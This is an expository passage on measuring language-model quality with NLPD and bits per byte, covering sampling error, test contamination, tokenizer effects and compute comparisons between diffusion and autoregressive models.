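Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, altered training text so that a model could train on it many times without memorizing it. They replaced some tokens with random ones, reversed the text, or had the model predict a token further ahead. Their eight final models had 150 million parameters and trained on 75 million tokens, a fortieth of the compute-optimal amount. NLPD separated the models clearly, ranging from 4.000 nats per token for the baseline, trained on unaltered text, to 3.792 for a combination of all three methods.

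Several benchmarks did not separate the eight models at all. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, every model scored zero. On three others, every model gave the most common answer. Chen, Zhang and colleagues dropped these tests, but on some of the five they kept, the models still scored close to chance. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible of four endings to a description, the models scored between 25.1 and 26.2 percent, while random guessing scores 25 percent.

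NLPD can fall while accuracy is still zero because it falls whenever the model gives the correct token a higher probability, even if another token remains more likely. If a model raises the probability of the right word from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 while a wrong word stays at 1 in 10, its NLPD on that word falls from 9.2 to 4.6 nats, but its accuracy remains zero. This kind of progress can later look like a sudden jump in accuracy. However, an average over ordinary text does not show which skill is improving, so a falling NLPD does not guarantee that the model will soon solve a particular task.

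### Sampling error

The standard error of measured accuracy is √(s(1 − s)/n), where s is the true accuracy and n is the number of independent questions. With 1,000 questions and a true accuracy of 50 percent, it is 1.6 percentage points. If two such models are tested on separate sets of 1,000 questions, the standard error of the gap between them is 2.2 points, and a one-point gap would exceed two standard errors only with about 20,000 questions per model. Giving both models the same 1,000 questions reduces the standard error of the gap, to about 1 point if exactly one of the two is right on 10 percent of them.

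Every token contributes a continuous score to NLPD, and held-out text is plentiful because nobody has to write questions or reference answers. If token losses were independent with a standard deviation of 3 nats, their average over a million tokens would have a standard error of 0.003 nats.

The real error is larger, because a page in a rare language or on an obscure subject is hard throughout. If every document has m tokens, and any two tokens in the same document have a correlation of ρ, the standard error over N tokens is

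$$\mathrm{SE} = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{N}}\,\sqrt{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

With 1,000 tokens per document and a correlation of 0.05, the error is 7.1 times larger than if the tokens were independent. A million tokens then give an error of 0.021 nats, the same as about 20,000 independent tokens would give, and 100 million tokens give an error of 0.002 nats. Researchers don't have to guess the correlation if they average the loss within each document and calculate the error from the spread between documents.

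Even with this correction, NLPD is much more sensitive than accuracy. With Hoffmann's constants, doubling the compute for a 10-billion-parameter model lowers its NLPD by about 0.04 nats, which is 20 standard errors on 100 million tokens but only two on one million. Chen, Zhang and colleagues found that a difference of 0.05 nats between their models corresponded to a difference of only 1 to 2 points in average accuracy. By that rough conversion, which comes from far smaller models, the same doubling would raise accuracy by about one point, less than one standard error on a 1,000-question test.

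### Variation between training runs

Two runs of the same recipe also differ by chance, and a large test set does not remove that variation. Min (2026) measured it in *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, a study of the best batch size (the number of text sequences a model processes per update) for training repeatedly on the same billion tokens. Min trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on three separately drawn sets of text and scored each run on 100 million held-out tokens. The standard deviation of the NLPD across the three sets was 0.0002 to 0.003 nats, depending on the batch size. The gap in NLPD between the best batch size and the largest one was 0.147 nats, more than 40 times the largest of those standard deviations. Three runs give only a crude estimate of the standard deviation, but a batch of 64 sequences was best for all three sets.

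Min also scored eight benchmarks both by accuracy and by the bits per byte of the answers. The accuracy curves were irregular, and the bits-per-byte curves were generally smoother. Where a curve had a clear best batch size, it was again near 64. Both scores used the same models and questions, so much of the irregularity must come from counting right answers instead of using the probabilities. Some irregularity remained under bits per byte, where the 474-million-parameter model's average over all eight benchmarks still had no clean minimum.

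Chen, Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern in a June 2026 study. All seven models trained on altered text beat the baseline's mean accuracy of 41.0 percent, by 0.2 to 2.3 points, which suggests that lower NLPD helped overall. But the model with the lowest NLPD came second in accuracy, and the most accurate model had only the fourth-lowest NLPD. The researchers concluded that single benchmarks were too noisy to rank the methods.

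The overall gain is also less certain than it looks, because much of it comes from COPA, a two-option test of cause and effect with 100 questions and a standard error of 5 points. On the other four benchmarks, the average gains range from −0.2 to 1.0 points, and one of the seven models falls below the baseline.

NLPD is precise, but it can favour a model that does worse on benchmarks. Min tried DiLoCo, a method in which groups of processors train separate copies of a model and merge them at intervals. After 5,722 updates, the DiLoCo model had an NLPD of 3.128 and scored 45.8 percent on HellaSwag. An ordinary run of the same length had a lower NLPD, 3.091, but scored only 40.7 percent. The HellaSwag advantage is unlikely to be chance, because DiLoCo beat the better of two ordinary runs by 1.7 to 3.1 points at all four training lengths. Min describes this as one of the few settings where the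 two measures consistently led to different conclusions.

### Chance floors, wrong labels and saturation

Accuracy also gives credit for lucky guesses, and adding more questions would not fix this. On a four-option test, a model that knows the answers to a share κ of the questions and guesses the rest scores κ + (1 − κ)/4 on average. A score of 28 percent therefore corresponds to knowing 4 percent of the answers. With 1,000 questions, the standard error of that 4 percent is 1.9 points, almost half the estimate.

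Wrong labels in a benchmark lower the accuracy that a correct model can reach. If 5 percent of the reference answers are wrong, a model that is always right scores 95 percent, and a model can score higher only by reproducing the mistakes. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) notes that some benchmarks have high error rates. NLPD on ordinary text needs no labels, because the target is always the next token. Typing errors and random strings only add to the irreducible term, which cancels when models are compared. Wrong labels do affect NLPD when it is measured on benchmark answers. If 5 percent of the reference answers are wrong and a model gives each of those a probability of 0.001, each contributes 6.9 nats, which adds 0.35 nats to the model's average.

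Benchmark scores also depend on the scoring rule, as the comparison of cloze and lettered formats showed, and on the prompt, the surrounding software and how much computation the model may use for each answer.

Finally, benchmarks saturate. ARC-AGI-3 is a reasoning test of whether an AI system can work out how unfamiliar interactive environments function. The ARC Prize Foundation reported in *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026) that humans could solve all of the environments while the leading models scored under 1 percent. In November, the foundation verified a score of 100 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra (Zvi Mowshowitz, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, 2026). That run used a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, and the same model scored 70.3 percent on the standard setup. In eight months, the test went from being too hard to separate the leading models to leaving no room for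 improvement under one setup.

A score near either end of the scale is also a blunt measure. Ho, Denain and colleagues model a benchmark score as

$$\text{score} = \sigma\big(\alpha\,(C - D)\big),$$

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how sharply the benchmark separates models, and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. The slope of this curve is αs(1 − s) at a score of s. It is 25 times smaller at 1 percent or 99 percent than at 50 percent. Sampling error also shrinks near the ends, but only fivefold, so an estimate of C from a score of 99 percent is about five times less precise than one from a score of 50 percent. At exactly 100 percent, the score gives no upper limit on capability.

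NLPD also flattens as it approaches the irreducible term, but more gradually than benchmark accuracy does. For the trillion-parameter model in the earlier scaling table, doubling the compute would lower the NLPD by only about 0.01 nats. That is a quarter of the gain at 10 billion parameters, but it is still five standard errors on 100 million tokens under the assumptions above.

### Forecasting GPT-4

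Because NLPD changes smoothly with compute, OpenAI could forecast GPT-4's NLPD before it finished training the model. Its staff fitted a power law to the NLPDs of smaller models trained with the same method, and extrapolated it to GPT-4's compute. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the small models as using 10,000 times less compute and shows GPT-4's final NLPD falling on the predicted line. The test data were code from OpenAI's own codebase, which was not in the training set. OpenAI chose NLPD because it tends to be less noisy than other measures across different amounts of compute.

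The forecast let OpenAI check that its training system worked as intended, since a final NLPD well above the line would have been a reason to look for a fault. The company did not publish the compute or the fitted constants, so outsiders cannot repeat the calculation. Marin's registered forecast is easier to check. Researchers have also built formulas that forecast accuracy, but these need an extra step to get from NLPD or compute to task results.

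### Algorithmic progress at a fixed perplexity

Researchers can also use NLPD to measure how much training methods have improved. They choose a perplexity and compare how much compute models needed to reach it in different years. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) did this with 231 models from 2012 to 2023, tested on Wikipedia articles and the Penn Treebank, which includes newspaper text. These datasets had been in use long enough to compare old models with new ones.

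They started from Hoffmann's formula and replaced the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D with "effective" amounts that grow each year:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = N\,e^{a(Y-Y_0)}, \qquad D_{\text{eff}} = D\,e^{b(Y-Y_0)}.$$

Y is the publication year, Y₀ is a reference year, and a and b are the rates at which better methods increase the effective number of parameters and amount of data. Compute is proportional to N × D, so effective compute grows at the rate a + b. The fit implied that the compute needed to reach a given perplexity halved about every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. At that rate, a perplexity that took 10²¹ FLOPs to reach in 2016 would take about 10¹⁸ FLOPs in 2023.

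Extending the trend from 2014 to 2023 gives a gain equivalent to about 22,000 times more compute. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues warned that they had not directly observed a gain that large, and that some methods might help only at large scale. Gundlach and Fogelson (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by removing important innovations one at a time from small training runs. The innovations they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain, and they estimated that the rest of the literature added less than another tenfold.

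Epoch AI's explanation is that gains grow with scale. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 article by Anson Ho, summarizes the group's comparison of the Transformer with the LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time. The Transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than the LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOPs and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶, so no single number describes how much more efficient it is. Extrapolating to 10²³ FLOPs gives a factor of more than 20,000, but that scale is five orders of magnitude beyond the largest experiments. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, a later Epoch AI article, estimates progress at about 1.6 times a year when the data and model size stay fixed.

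Other researchers use benchmark results instead of perplexity. Ho, Denain and colleagues fitted their logistic model to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which put all the models on one capability scale. They then examined how much compute a given capability required. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* uses Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, a combined benchmark score, and tracks only models that reached a given score with less compute than any earlier model.

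| Estimate | Yardstick | Yearly reduction in compute needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Perplexity on established text datasets | 2.7× (1.8× to 6.3×) |
| Gundlach and Fogelson | NLPD in controlled runs, extrapolated to 10²³ FLOPs | 2.2× |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Combined scale from 38 benchmarks | 6× (1× to 50×) |
| MIRI | Intelligence Index | 60× |

The benchmark estimates are higher, but the four estimates also cover different years and select models differently. Post-training and data aimed at the tested tasks raise benchmark scores but may do little for perplexity on Wikipedia articles. Ho also suspects that training for benchmarks makes progress look somewhat faster than it is. Ho's best guess, including post-training, is a factor of 10 per year, with an 80 percent range of 2 to 50.

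These estimates all rely on effective compute, which is the actual training compute multiplied by the gain from better methods. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOPs and methods three times as efficient as an older recipe has an effective compute of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOPs relative to that recipe. In the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023), Anthropic promised to test for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and named NLPD on a test set as one way to track the increase. The 2024 version instead defined effective compute by performance on relevant tasks.

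### Does a drop in NLPD have a fixed meaning?

The main objection to NLPD is that drops of the same size can reflect different gains in capability, because NLPD averages over all tokens. If one token in a thousand depends on a hard calculation, and a model's loss on those tokens falls from 3 nats to 1, the average falls by 0.002 nats. A tiny improvement in predicting punctuation could lower it by the same amount.

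Benchmark scores have a similar weakness. Lizka (2026), in *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, argues that slopes and accelerations calculated from benchmark scores reveal nothing real unless the scores have natural units, which most do not. A rise from 10 to 20 percent need not be the same improvement as one from 80 to 90. Combining benchmarks does not fix this, because the spacing on the combined scale depends on the assumed S-shaped curve. GPT-5 scores 2.65 on the scale used by Ho, Denain and colleagues, and 150 on the Epoch AI index that grew out of their method.

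The combined scale has one advantage over NLPD. Ho, Denain and colleagues related the scale to the time skilled people need for the tasks a model can complete, and the fit was good (R² of 0.85). A drop in NLPD translates more naturally into compute. If a new method lowers a 10-billion-parameter model's NLPD by 0.04 nats, it has about the same effect as doubling the compute under the old method. That is enough for a developer to decide whether to adopt the method, but a user cannot tell from it which tasks the model can now do.

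The translation also fails for gains from post-training. According to Epoch AI, the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast from April 2024 as it had before. The acceleration began at about the time developers turned to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues left post-training out of their estimate, and effective compute calculated from the NLPD of ordinary text would miss most of the acceleration.

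## When can two models' scores be compared at equal compute?

The difference between two models' NLPDs shows which one predicts better only if both scores cover the same text, which neither model saw in training, and use the same units. Each score also has to come from a true likelihood, meaning that the model's probabilities for all possible texts sum to 1. A comparison at equal compute also requires counting FLOPs the same way for both models.

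Contest organizers can fix most of these conditions in advance. OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* describes a contest in which more than 1,000 participants competed for the lowest NLPD on a fixed collection of web text. Everyone had 10 minutes of training time on eight identical chips, and the model and its training code had to fit in 16 megabytes. OpenAI gave the scores in bits per byte, and one participant entered a new tokenizer. Even so, some entries that broke the rules got unusually strong scores, and other participants' AI coding agents copied them.

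### The test text must be new to both models

Test text that is also in a model's training data contaminates the score. A model gives memorized text a high probability, so its NLPD falls even though it predicts new text no better.

*Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of leaked test text by deliberately adding between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test set to ordinary web text. The test set has 5,000 competition problems with worked solutions. The models had 34 million to 344 million parameters and trained on 20 tokens per parameter. One copy of the test set is about 1.4 million tokens, or 0.02 percent of the largest model's training text.

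For each number of copies, a scaling law with an irreducible term was fitted to the NLPD of the solutions. The irreducible term was 3.594 nats per token without copies and 0.035 with 316 copies. Almost all the models trained with a single copy had an NLPD below 3.594, so according to the fitted formula no amount of compute would have let a clean model match them. This is an extrapolation from five small models, and 3.594 is probably well above the true entropy of the solutions.

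The contaminated models had memorized the solutions without learning to solve the problems. When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the problems or changed only the numbers, accuracy fell to the near-zero level of the clean models. This happened at every model size and contamination level they checked.

On the original problems, it took many more leaked copies to raise accuracy than to change NLPD. With up to 10 copies, the models solved hardly more problems than clean models did, and accuracy jumped to its ceiling only at about 100 copies. To pass, a model has to write a whole solution without straying from it, so a small leak can distort a comparison of NLPDs while leaving accuracy almost unchanged.

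Leaks in public training data are usually smaller and harder to see. In *Evaluation of LLMs in Speech is Often Flawed*, Tseng, Parcollet and colleagues (2025) searched the Pile for the test sentences of LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings used to test speech recognition. They found 6,873 of the 11,126 sentences, which together make up about one in a million of the Pile's tokens.

Tseng and colleagues first compared how well existing models trained on the Pile predicted the leaked and the other sentences. The leaked ones were slightly more predictable, but a simple model that had seen neither group also found them easier, so the difference did not show that the leak had helped. They then trained pairs of models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, adding 82 books that contain test sentences to the training data of one model in each pair. In one pair, the leak lowered the perplexity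 per word on the leaked sentences from 126.3 to 123.8, a gain of 0.02 nats per word. The gain on other sentences was much smaller or absent. Adding 82 unrelated audiobook texts instead lowered the perplexity on the test sentences by only 0.6, so the gain did not come simply from seeing more books.

A leak of this size matters because doubling the compute of a 10-billion-parameter model lowers its NLPD by only about 0.04 nats per token. The two studies had different results on whether more clean text removes the effect. Schaeffer and colleagues found that it diluted the leak, and that the NLPD of heavily contaminated models rose as they trained on more fresh text. Tseng and colleagues found roughly the same perplexity gap with 15 billion and 60 billion training tokens.

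Developers can remove the overlap with test data before training. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Language Model Fit* (Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) introduced Paloma, which measures perplexity on 546 kinds of English text and code. For their own models, the researchers deleted every training document that shared a paragraph with the test data, ignoring very short paragraphs. They did not filter code because its lines are short and often repeat by coincidence. Exact matching misses paragraphs with small variations, but it would still remove a book with a few altered words because the other paragraphs would match the test copy.

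The test text also has to be identical, because similar text can give very different scores. Magnusson and colleagues report in Paloma that one model had a perplexity of 391,171 on academic papers from one collection and 14 on papers from another. The collections overlap in subject, but their makers had processed the papers differently. A token is easier to predict with more text before it, so Paloma also fixes how text is fed to the model, with each document on its own and long documents split into separate pieces.

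Accuracy likewise depends on shared software. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the Language Model Evaluation Harness scored MATH's own reference solutions at about 70 percent. They fixed the fault with its developers, but scores from before August 23, 2025 may be wrong.

### Tokens are not a common unit

NLPD per token is comparable only between models with the same tokenizer. For example, one tokenizer might split a sentence into 8 tokens and another into 10. If two models, one for each tokenizer, both give the sentence a probability of 2⁻⁴⁰, the first has an NLPD of 40/8 = 5 bits per token and a perplexity of 32, while the second has an NLPD of 40/10 = 4 bits per token and a perplexity of 16. The second model looks better, although both predict the sentence equally well.

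Bits per byte corrects this by dividing the total by the length of the text, which is the same for both models:

$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{\text{tokens}}{\text{bytes}} \times \frac{\text{bits}}{\text{token}}.$$

In the example, this is 0.2 × 5 = 1 for one model and 0.25 × 4 = 1 for the other.

Magnusson and colleagues use bits per byte when they have to compare existing models with different vocabularies, because the number of bytes depends only on the text. But they consider this a partial fix and prefer to give every model the same vocabulary, because the vocabulary determines which sequences a model can spread its probability over. For example, a tokenizer might always encode "sofa" as one token, while the model also gives some probability to "so" followed by "fa". The usual calculation leaves out that second probability, even though both sequences spell the same word.

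The tokenizer also changes how much text a model can train on for a given compute budget. Two models of equal size use the same compute to train on 100 billion tokens, by the rule of six FLOPs per parameter per token. If one tokenizer averages 4.5 bytes per token and the other 5.1, the second model trains on 13 percent more text.

### Untrained models do not tie

Many papers describe bits per byte as independent of the tokenizer. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where to Find Them*, tested this with untrained models. They assumed that an untrained model gives each of the V tokens in its vocabulary probability 1/V, so each token takes log₂ V bits to encode. A larger vocabulary increases the bits per token but splits the text into fewer tokens.

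They built vocabularies of every size from 256 to about a million with byte pair encoding (BPE), a method that starts from single bytes and repeatedly merges the most common adjacent pair into a new token. Their results on English web text imply these values:

| Vocabulary size | Bits per token | Tokens per byte | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 8.0 | 1.000 | 8.00 |
| 24,114 | 14.6 | 0.222 | 3.24 |
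| 1,048,576 | 20.0 | 0.197 | 3.93 |

The score is lowest at a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens. A vocabulary 43 times larger cuts the number of tokens by only 12 percent but raises the score per token by 37 percent. The minimum is at 8,271 tokens for computer code, 504 for Hindi and 117,360 for Russian. Chinese has no minimum within the range.

An untrained model that chooses uniformly among tokens still favours ordinary English over random bytes, because BPE has learned to turn common strings into single tokens. If the tokenizer instead cut text into blocks of two or three bytes, an untrained model would score exactly 8 bits per byte, whatever the block length.

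This head start applies at the beginning of training. A perfect model would reach the same bits per byte with any tokenizer that preserves the whole text. Schaeffer and Koyejo examined a public collection, released by Clara Meister in 2026, in which the same 24-layer network was trained on the same documents with 85 tokenizers. They measured bits per byte on the text of four benchmarks, including the reference answers, and correlated it with the benchmark scores. If models with lower bits per byte scored higher, the correlations would be strongly negative.

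| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation of bits per byte with score |
|---|---|---|
| BLiMP | English grammar | +0.02 |
| MBPP | Short Python programs | −0.22 |
| HumanEval | Python functions | −0.28 |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | −0.30 |

Even the strongest correlation accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in scores. This is partly because of noise, as scores differ between tokenizers only 1.2 to 2.4 times as much as between repeated runs with one tokenizer. The noise limits the correlation any measure could achieve to between 0.51 and 0.90, depending on the benchmark, but all four correlations are less than half of their limits. Bits per byte also depends on the format and exact wording of an answer, which mostly don't affect the benchmark scores.

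Tomasz Limisiewicz, a researcher who has studied how to choose tokenizers, objected that bits per byte should be measured on held-out text like the model's training data, where it gives a good early signal. The same collection partly supports this. On a held-out mixture of web pages, mathematics and code, the rank correlation between bits per byte and GSM8K scores was −0.65, against −0.22 on the text of GSM8K itself. For the other three benchmarks it ranged from −0.26 to +0.11. Schaeffer and Koyejo reply that the stronger figure cannot reflect how well a model predicts GSM8K. That is a fair point about what the figure means, but a developer who only wants to choose a tokenizer for mathematics could still use the figure.

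### Why no metric can satisfy every demand

Schaeffer and Koyejo then prove that no metric can have all three properties that a comparison across tokenizers seems to need:

- With a given tokenizer, only the true distribution gets the best expected score. NLPD has this property because it is a strictly proper scoring rule.
- Two models that give every text the same probability get the same score, however their tokenizers cut the text.
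- Untrained models get the same score with every tokenizer.

Two untrained models, A and B, that use different tokenizers and make different predictions do not tie if the text follows A's distribution. A sufficiently flexible model could use A's tokenizer and copy B's predictions exactly. This copy would tie with B, because their predictions are identical, but it would score worse than A, because only the true distribution gets the best score. A therefore scores better than B.

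Bits per byte has the first two properties, but it doesn't give untrained models with different tokenizers the same score. Subtracting each tokenizer's untrained score fixes this, but identical predictions then get different scores. For example, with the vocabularies in the first table above, if two trained models both reach 1.0 bits per byte, the one with a vocabulary of 24,114 tokens would have improved by 2.24 bits per byte and the one with a million tokens by 2.93.

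Tao and colleagues (2024) tried a related correction, the unigram-normalized loss, which divides the probability of each token by how often that token occurs. As evidence for it, they reported a correlation of 0.989 with bits per character, which is bits per byte times a constant on any one text. But the models in their 56 runs ranged from 33 million to 1.13 billion parameters, and larger models do better on both measures. When Schaeffer and Koyejo removed the effect of model size, the correlation fell to 0.057. The best vocabulary size also depended on the measure. Bits per character was lowest at the largest size tested, 96,256 tokens, while the unigram-normalized loss was lowest between 10,240 and 48,128.

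The right metric depends on the question. Bits per byte measures how well a model and its tokenizer together predict a text, and any advantage from the tokenizer is a legitimate part of that result. It is misleading only as a measure of what the network itself has learned. Using one tokenizer for every model, as Magnusson and colleagues recommend, avoids having to choose between metrics.

### Each score must be a true likelihood

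The NLPD is exact for an autoregressive language model, which predicts each token from the tokens before it. The model can even train on the test text if each passage is scored first. OpenAI accepted a Parameter Golf entry that did this, because every prediction still depended only on earlier text.

During training, a masked diffusion model receives text with a random share of the tokens hidden and predicts the hidden tokens from the visible ones. To generate text, it starts with every position hidden and reveals tokens in steps, often several at once. *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that open models of this kind generate text about 2.5 times as fast as autoregressive models of comparable accuracy.

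The probability that a diffusion model assigns to a text depends on the order in which it reveals the tokens. Say a text has two tokens, and its probability is 0.4 if the left token comes first and 0.1 if the right one does. If the order is random, the text has a probability of 0.25, and its total negative log probability is 1.386 nats. A text of 2,048 tokens has far too many orders for this calculation, so researchers estimate the average of the negative logarithms instead, which in the example is (0.916 + 2.303)/2 = 1.609 nats.

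Because the logarithm is concave, this average is an upper bound on the true NLPD. Researchers call it the negative ELBO ("evidence lower bound") because its negative is a lower bound on the log probability. Published NLPDs of image models are often upper bounds of this kind.

The bound also assumes that tokens are revealed in random order, whereas the usual software reveals the token the model is most confident about. *DUEL* (Turok, De Sa and Kuleshov, 2026) uses a fixed rule of this kind to calculate a text's exact probability. At each step, the rule picks the next hidden position from the model's predictions. The software records the probability the model gave to the true token there, reveals that token and repeats. The rule depends only on visible tokens, so each text has exactly one order and the probabilities of all texts sum to 1.

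Exact scoring takes a lot of compute because it requires one pass through the model for every token. In the study by Wang and colleagues, scoring the masked diffusion models took 8,384 GPU-hours, compared with 2,393 for training them.

### Diffusion and autoregressive models at equal compute

In a widely cited 2025 study, Nie and colleagues concluded that masked diffusion models need about 16 times as much training compute as autoregressive models to reach the same perplexity. They compared the diffusion models' ELBO with the autoregressive models' exact NLPD. Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison with about 1,700 models of ten kinds, one autoregressive and nine diffusion. All used the same training text, the same tokenizer, and the same validation set of about 100 million tokens.

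Wang and colleagues first ran an equal-compute sweep. They set five budgets between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ FLOPs and trained seven to ten sizes of each kind of model at each budget. Every model trained on as many tokens as its budget allowed, so larger models trained on fewer tokens.

Each design's FLOPs were counted in full, rather than estimated with the rule of six FLOPs per parameter per token. That rule omits the compute for attention scores, which determine how much each position draws on the others. In a model with 268 million parameters, these scores take 10 percent of the FLOPs if the model is autoregressive and 18 percent if it is a masked diffusion model, in which every position attends to all the others. Using the rule would have given the diffusion models more compute than the autoregressive ones.

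The second step was to find the best model at each compute budget. At 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, the autoregressive model with 206 million parameters had an NLPD of 2.512, the one with 472 million had 2.456, and the one with 1.7 billion had 2.468. The smallest model had too little capacity, and the largest was trained on too little text. Wang and colleagues fitted a parabola to the NLPDs against the logarithm of model size and used its lowest point as the best NLPD for that budget.

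They then fitted a power law to the five lowest points of each kind of model. With C as the compute in FLOPs, the laws for autoregressive (AR) and masked diffusion (MD) models are

$$L_{\text{AR}} = 40.95\,C^{-0.0618}, \qquad L_{\text{MD}} = 57.87\,C^{-0.0659}.$$

The compute multiple is the ratio between the FLOPs that the two kinds of model need to reach the same NLPD. At 10²⁰ FLOPs, the masked diffusion law gives

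$$L_{\text{MD}} = 57.87 \times 10^{-0.0659 \times 20} = 57.87 \times 10^{-1.318} = 2.783 \text{ nats per token}.$$

Setting the autoregressive law equal to 2.783 and solving for the compute gives

$$C_{\text{AR}} = \left(\frac{40.95}{2.783}\right)^{1/0.0618} \approx 7.9 \times 10^{18}, \qquad \frac{10^{20}}{7.9 \times 10^{18}} \approx 12.7.$$

Wang and colleagues report 12.8. They started from the measured NLPD at 10²⁰ FLOPs instead of the fitted one, and the published constants are rounded.

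Because the curves are so flat, a 1 percent higher NLPD raises the multiple by about 17 percent. The multiple also depends on the direction of the comparison. The diffusion model would need 10.5 times as much compute to match the autoregressive model's NLPD at 10²⁰ FLOPs. Wang and colleagues prefer the other direction because this estimate extends the diffusion law to about 10²¹ FLOPs, ten times the largest budget in the fit.

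### How the gap fell from 17.8 to 3.0

Scoring with the ELBO gave the masked diffusion models a multiple of 17.8, close to the earlier study's 16. Exact scoring gave the same models a multiple of 12.8. It lowered their NLPD by only about 0.05 nats, or 2 percent, but the curve is so flat that this reduced the multiple by 28 percent.

The rest of the reduction came from changes in design. Block diffusion splits the text into blocks, works through them from left to right, and uses diffusion only within each block. An encoder–decoder model also divides its layers between reading the finished text and filling in the current block, so each training step takes less compute. The table shows the results at 10²⁰ FLOPs, along with average accuracy on eight benchmarks.

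| Model | Multiple, exact NLPD | Multiple, ELBO | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | 1 | – | 44.5% |
| Encoder–decoder, blocks of 4 tokens | 3.0 | 4.2 | 42.3% |
| Encoder–decoder, blocks of 8 | 4.6 | 7.1 | 42.6% |
| Encoder–decoder, blocks of 16 | 6.3 | 9.8 | 41.3% |
| Encoder–decoder, blocks of 32 | 7.8 | 12.0 | 41.5% |
| Block diffusion, blocks of 32 | 9.6 | 16.5 | 41.3% |
| Masked diffusion, whole text | 12.8 | 17.8 | 40.9% |

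Blocks of 32 tokens lowered the multiple only from 17.8 to 16.5 when models were scored with the ELBO, but from 12.8 to 9.6 with exact scoring. The ELBO exceeds the exact value by more for some designs than for others. At 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, the excess was about 0.05 nats for the best whole-text model and 0.09 for the best model with blocks of 32. Unlike the entropy of the text, this excess does not cancel when two models are compared, so a bound can mislead even in a comparison between two diffusion models.

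Smaller blocks narrow the gap partly by making the model more like an autoregressive one. With blocks of one token, the model would predict one token at a time, and with blocks of four it can generate at most four tokens at once, which limits its speed advantage. Wang and colleagues chose blocks of 8 to 32 tokens as their main range because those sizes make good use of a chip's computing units when it serves several users at a time. For these blocks, the best multiples were between 4.6 and 7.8.

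Exact scoring also depends on the rule for revealing tokens. Wang and colleagues scored every model as if it revealed one token at a time, and they note that other rules may give different values. A model that reveals several tokens at once to save time could have a higher NLPD. Kuleshov, a co-author, also co-wrote the papers that introduced exact scoring, block diffusion and the encoder–decoder design, so replication by another group would be valuable.

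The sweep slightly favoured the encoder–decoder models, because Wang and colleagues trained each size with many splits of the layers and kept the best, which favours lucky runs. But a simple formula for the split came within 0.005 nats of the best result in 84 percent of cases. An error of 0.005 nats would change the multiple by about 3 percent, far less than the difference between 4.1 for block diffusion and 3.0 for the encoder–decoder model, both with blocks of four.

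All these multiples depend on having enough fresh text. Two earlier studies that Wang and colleagues cite found that masked diffusion eventually overtakes the autoregressive model when both train many times on the same limited text.

### Does the gap hold at a larger budget?

Wang and colleagues also trained autoregressive models and two kinds of encoder–decoder models at 3 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, a budget they had left out of the fits. All three had an NLPD about 1.1 percent higher than their power laws predicted, which is what an irreducible term would cause. Adding a shared irreducible term of 1.5 nats to the fits removed nearly all of the error, but they could not estimate the term precisely from the five smaller budgets.

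The difference between the models was much easier to predict than their absolute scores. For blocks of 16 tokens, the predicted gap to the autoregressive model was 0.257 nats and the actual gap was 0.262. For blocks of 32, the predicted gap was 0.294 and the actual gap was 0.297.

A constant gap in nats does not mean a constant compute multiple, because making up the same difference in NLPD takes more compute as the curves flatten. Applying the same calculation to the measured values at 3 × 10²⁰ FLOPs gives a multiple of about 7 for blocks of 16 and about 9 for blocks of 32, up from 6.3 and 7.8 at 10²⁰. These figures are rough because Wang and colleagues tried only three model sizes of each kind at the larger budget, but they suggest that the multiples in the table could be too low for much larger models.

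### Does accuracy follow the same order?

Wang and colleagues tested the best model of each kind at each compute budget on eleven benchmarks and kept eight. They dropped one because accuracy stayed at chance, another because accuracy fell as compute grew, and COPA because it has only 100 questions and would have contributed about two-thirds of the variance of the average.

The comparison covered five kinds of model: autoregressive, encoder–decoder with blocks of 4, encoder–decoder with blocks of 32, block diffusion with blocks of 32, and whole-text masked diffusion. At the three largest compute budgets, ranking the models by accuracy gave the same order as ranking them by NLPD. At the two smallest, the rankings differed slightly, but the differences were within the noise. Choosing among the listed answers with exact scores instead of the ELBO raised the diffusion models' average accuracy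 by 0.4 to 1.1 points.

NLPD and benchmark accuracy agree less closely across all ten kinds of model. At 10²⁰ FLOPs, the encoder–decoder model with blocks of 8 was slightly more accurate than the one with blocks of 4, although its NLPD was higher. Judging by the published errors, the standard error of an eight-benchmark average is about 0.4 points, so these scores cannot rank diffusion models that are this close. The autoregressive model's lead of about 2 points is too large to be noise.

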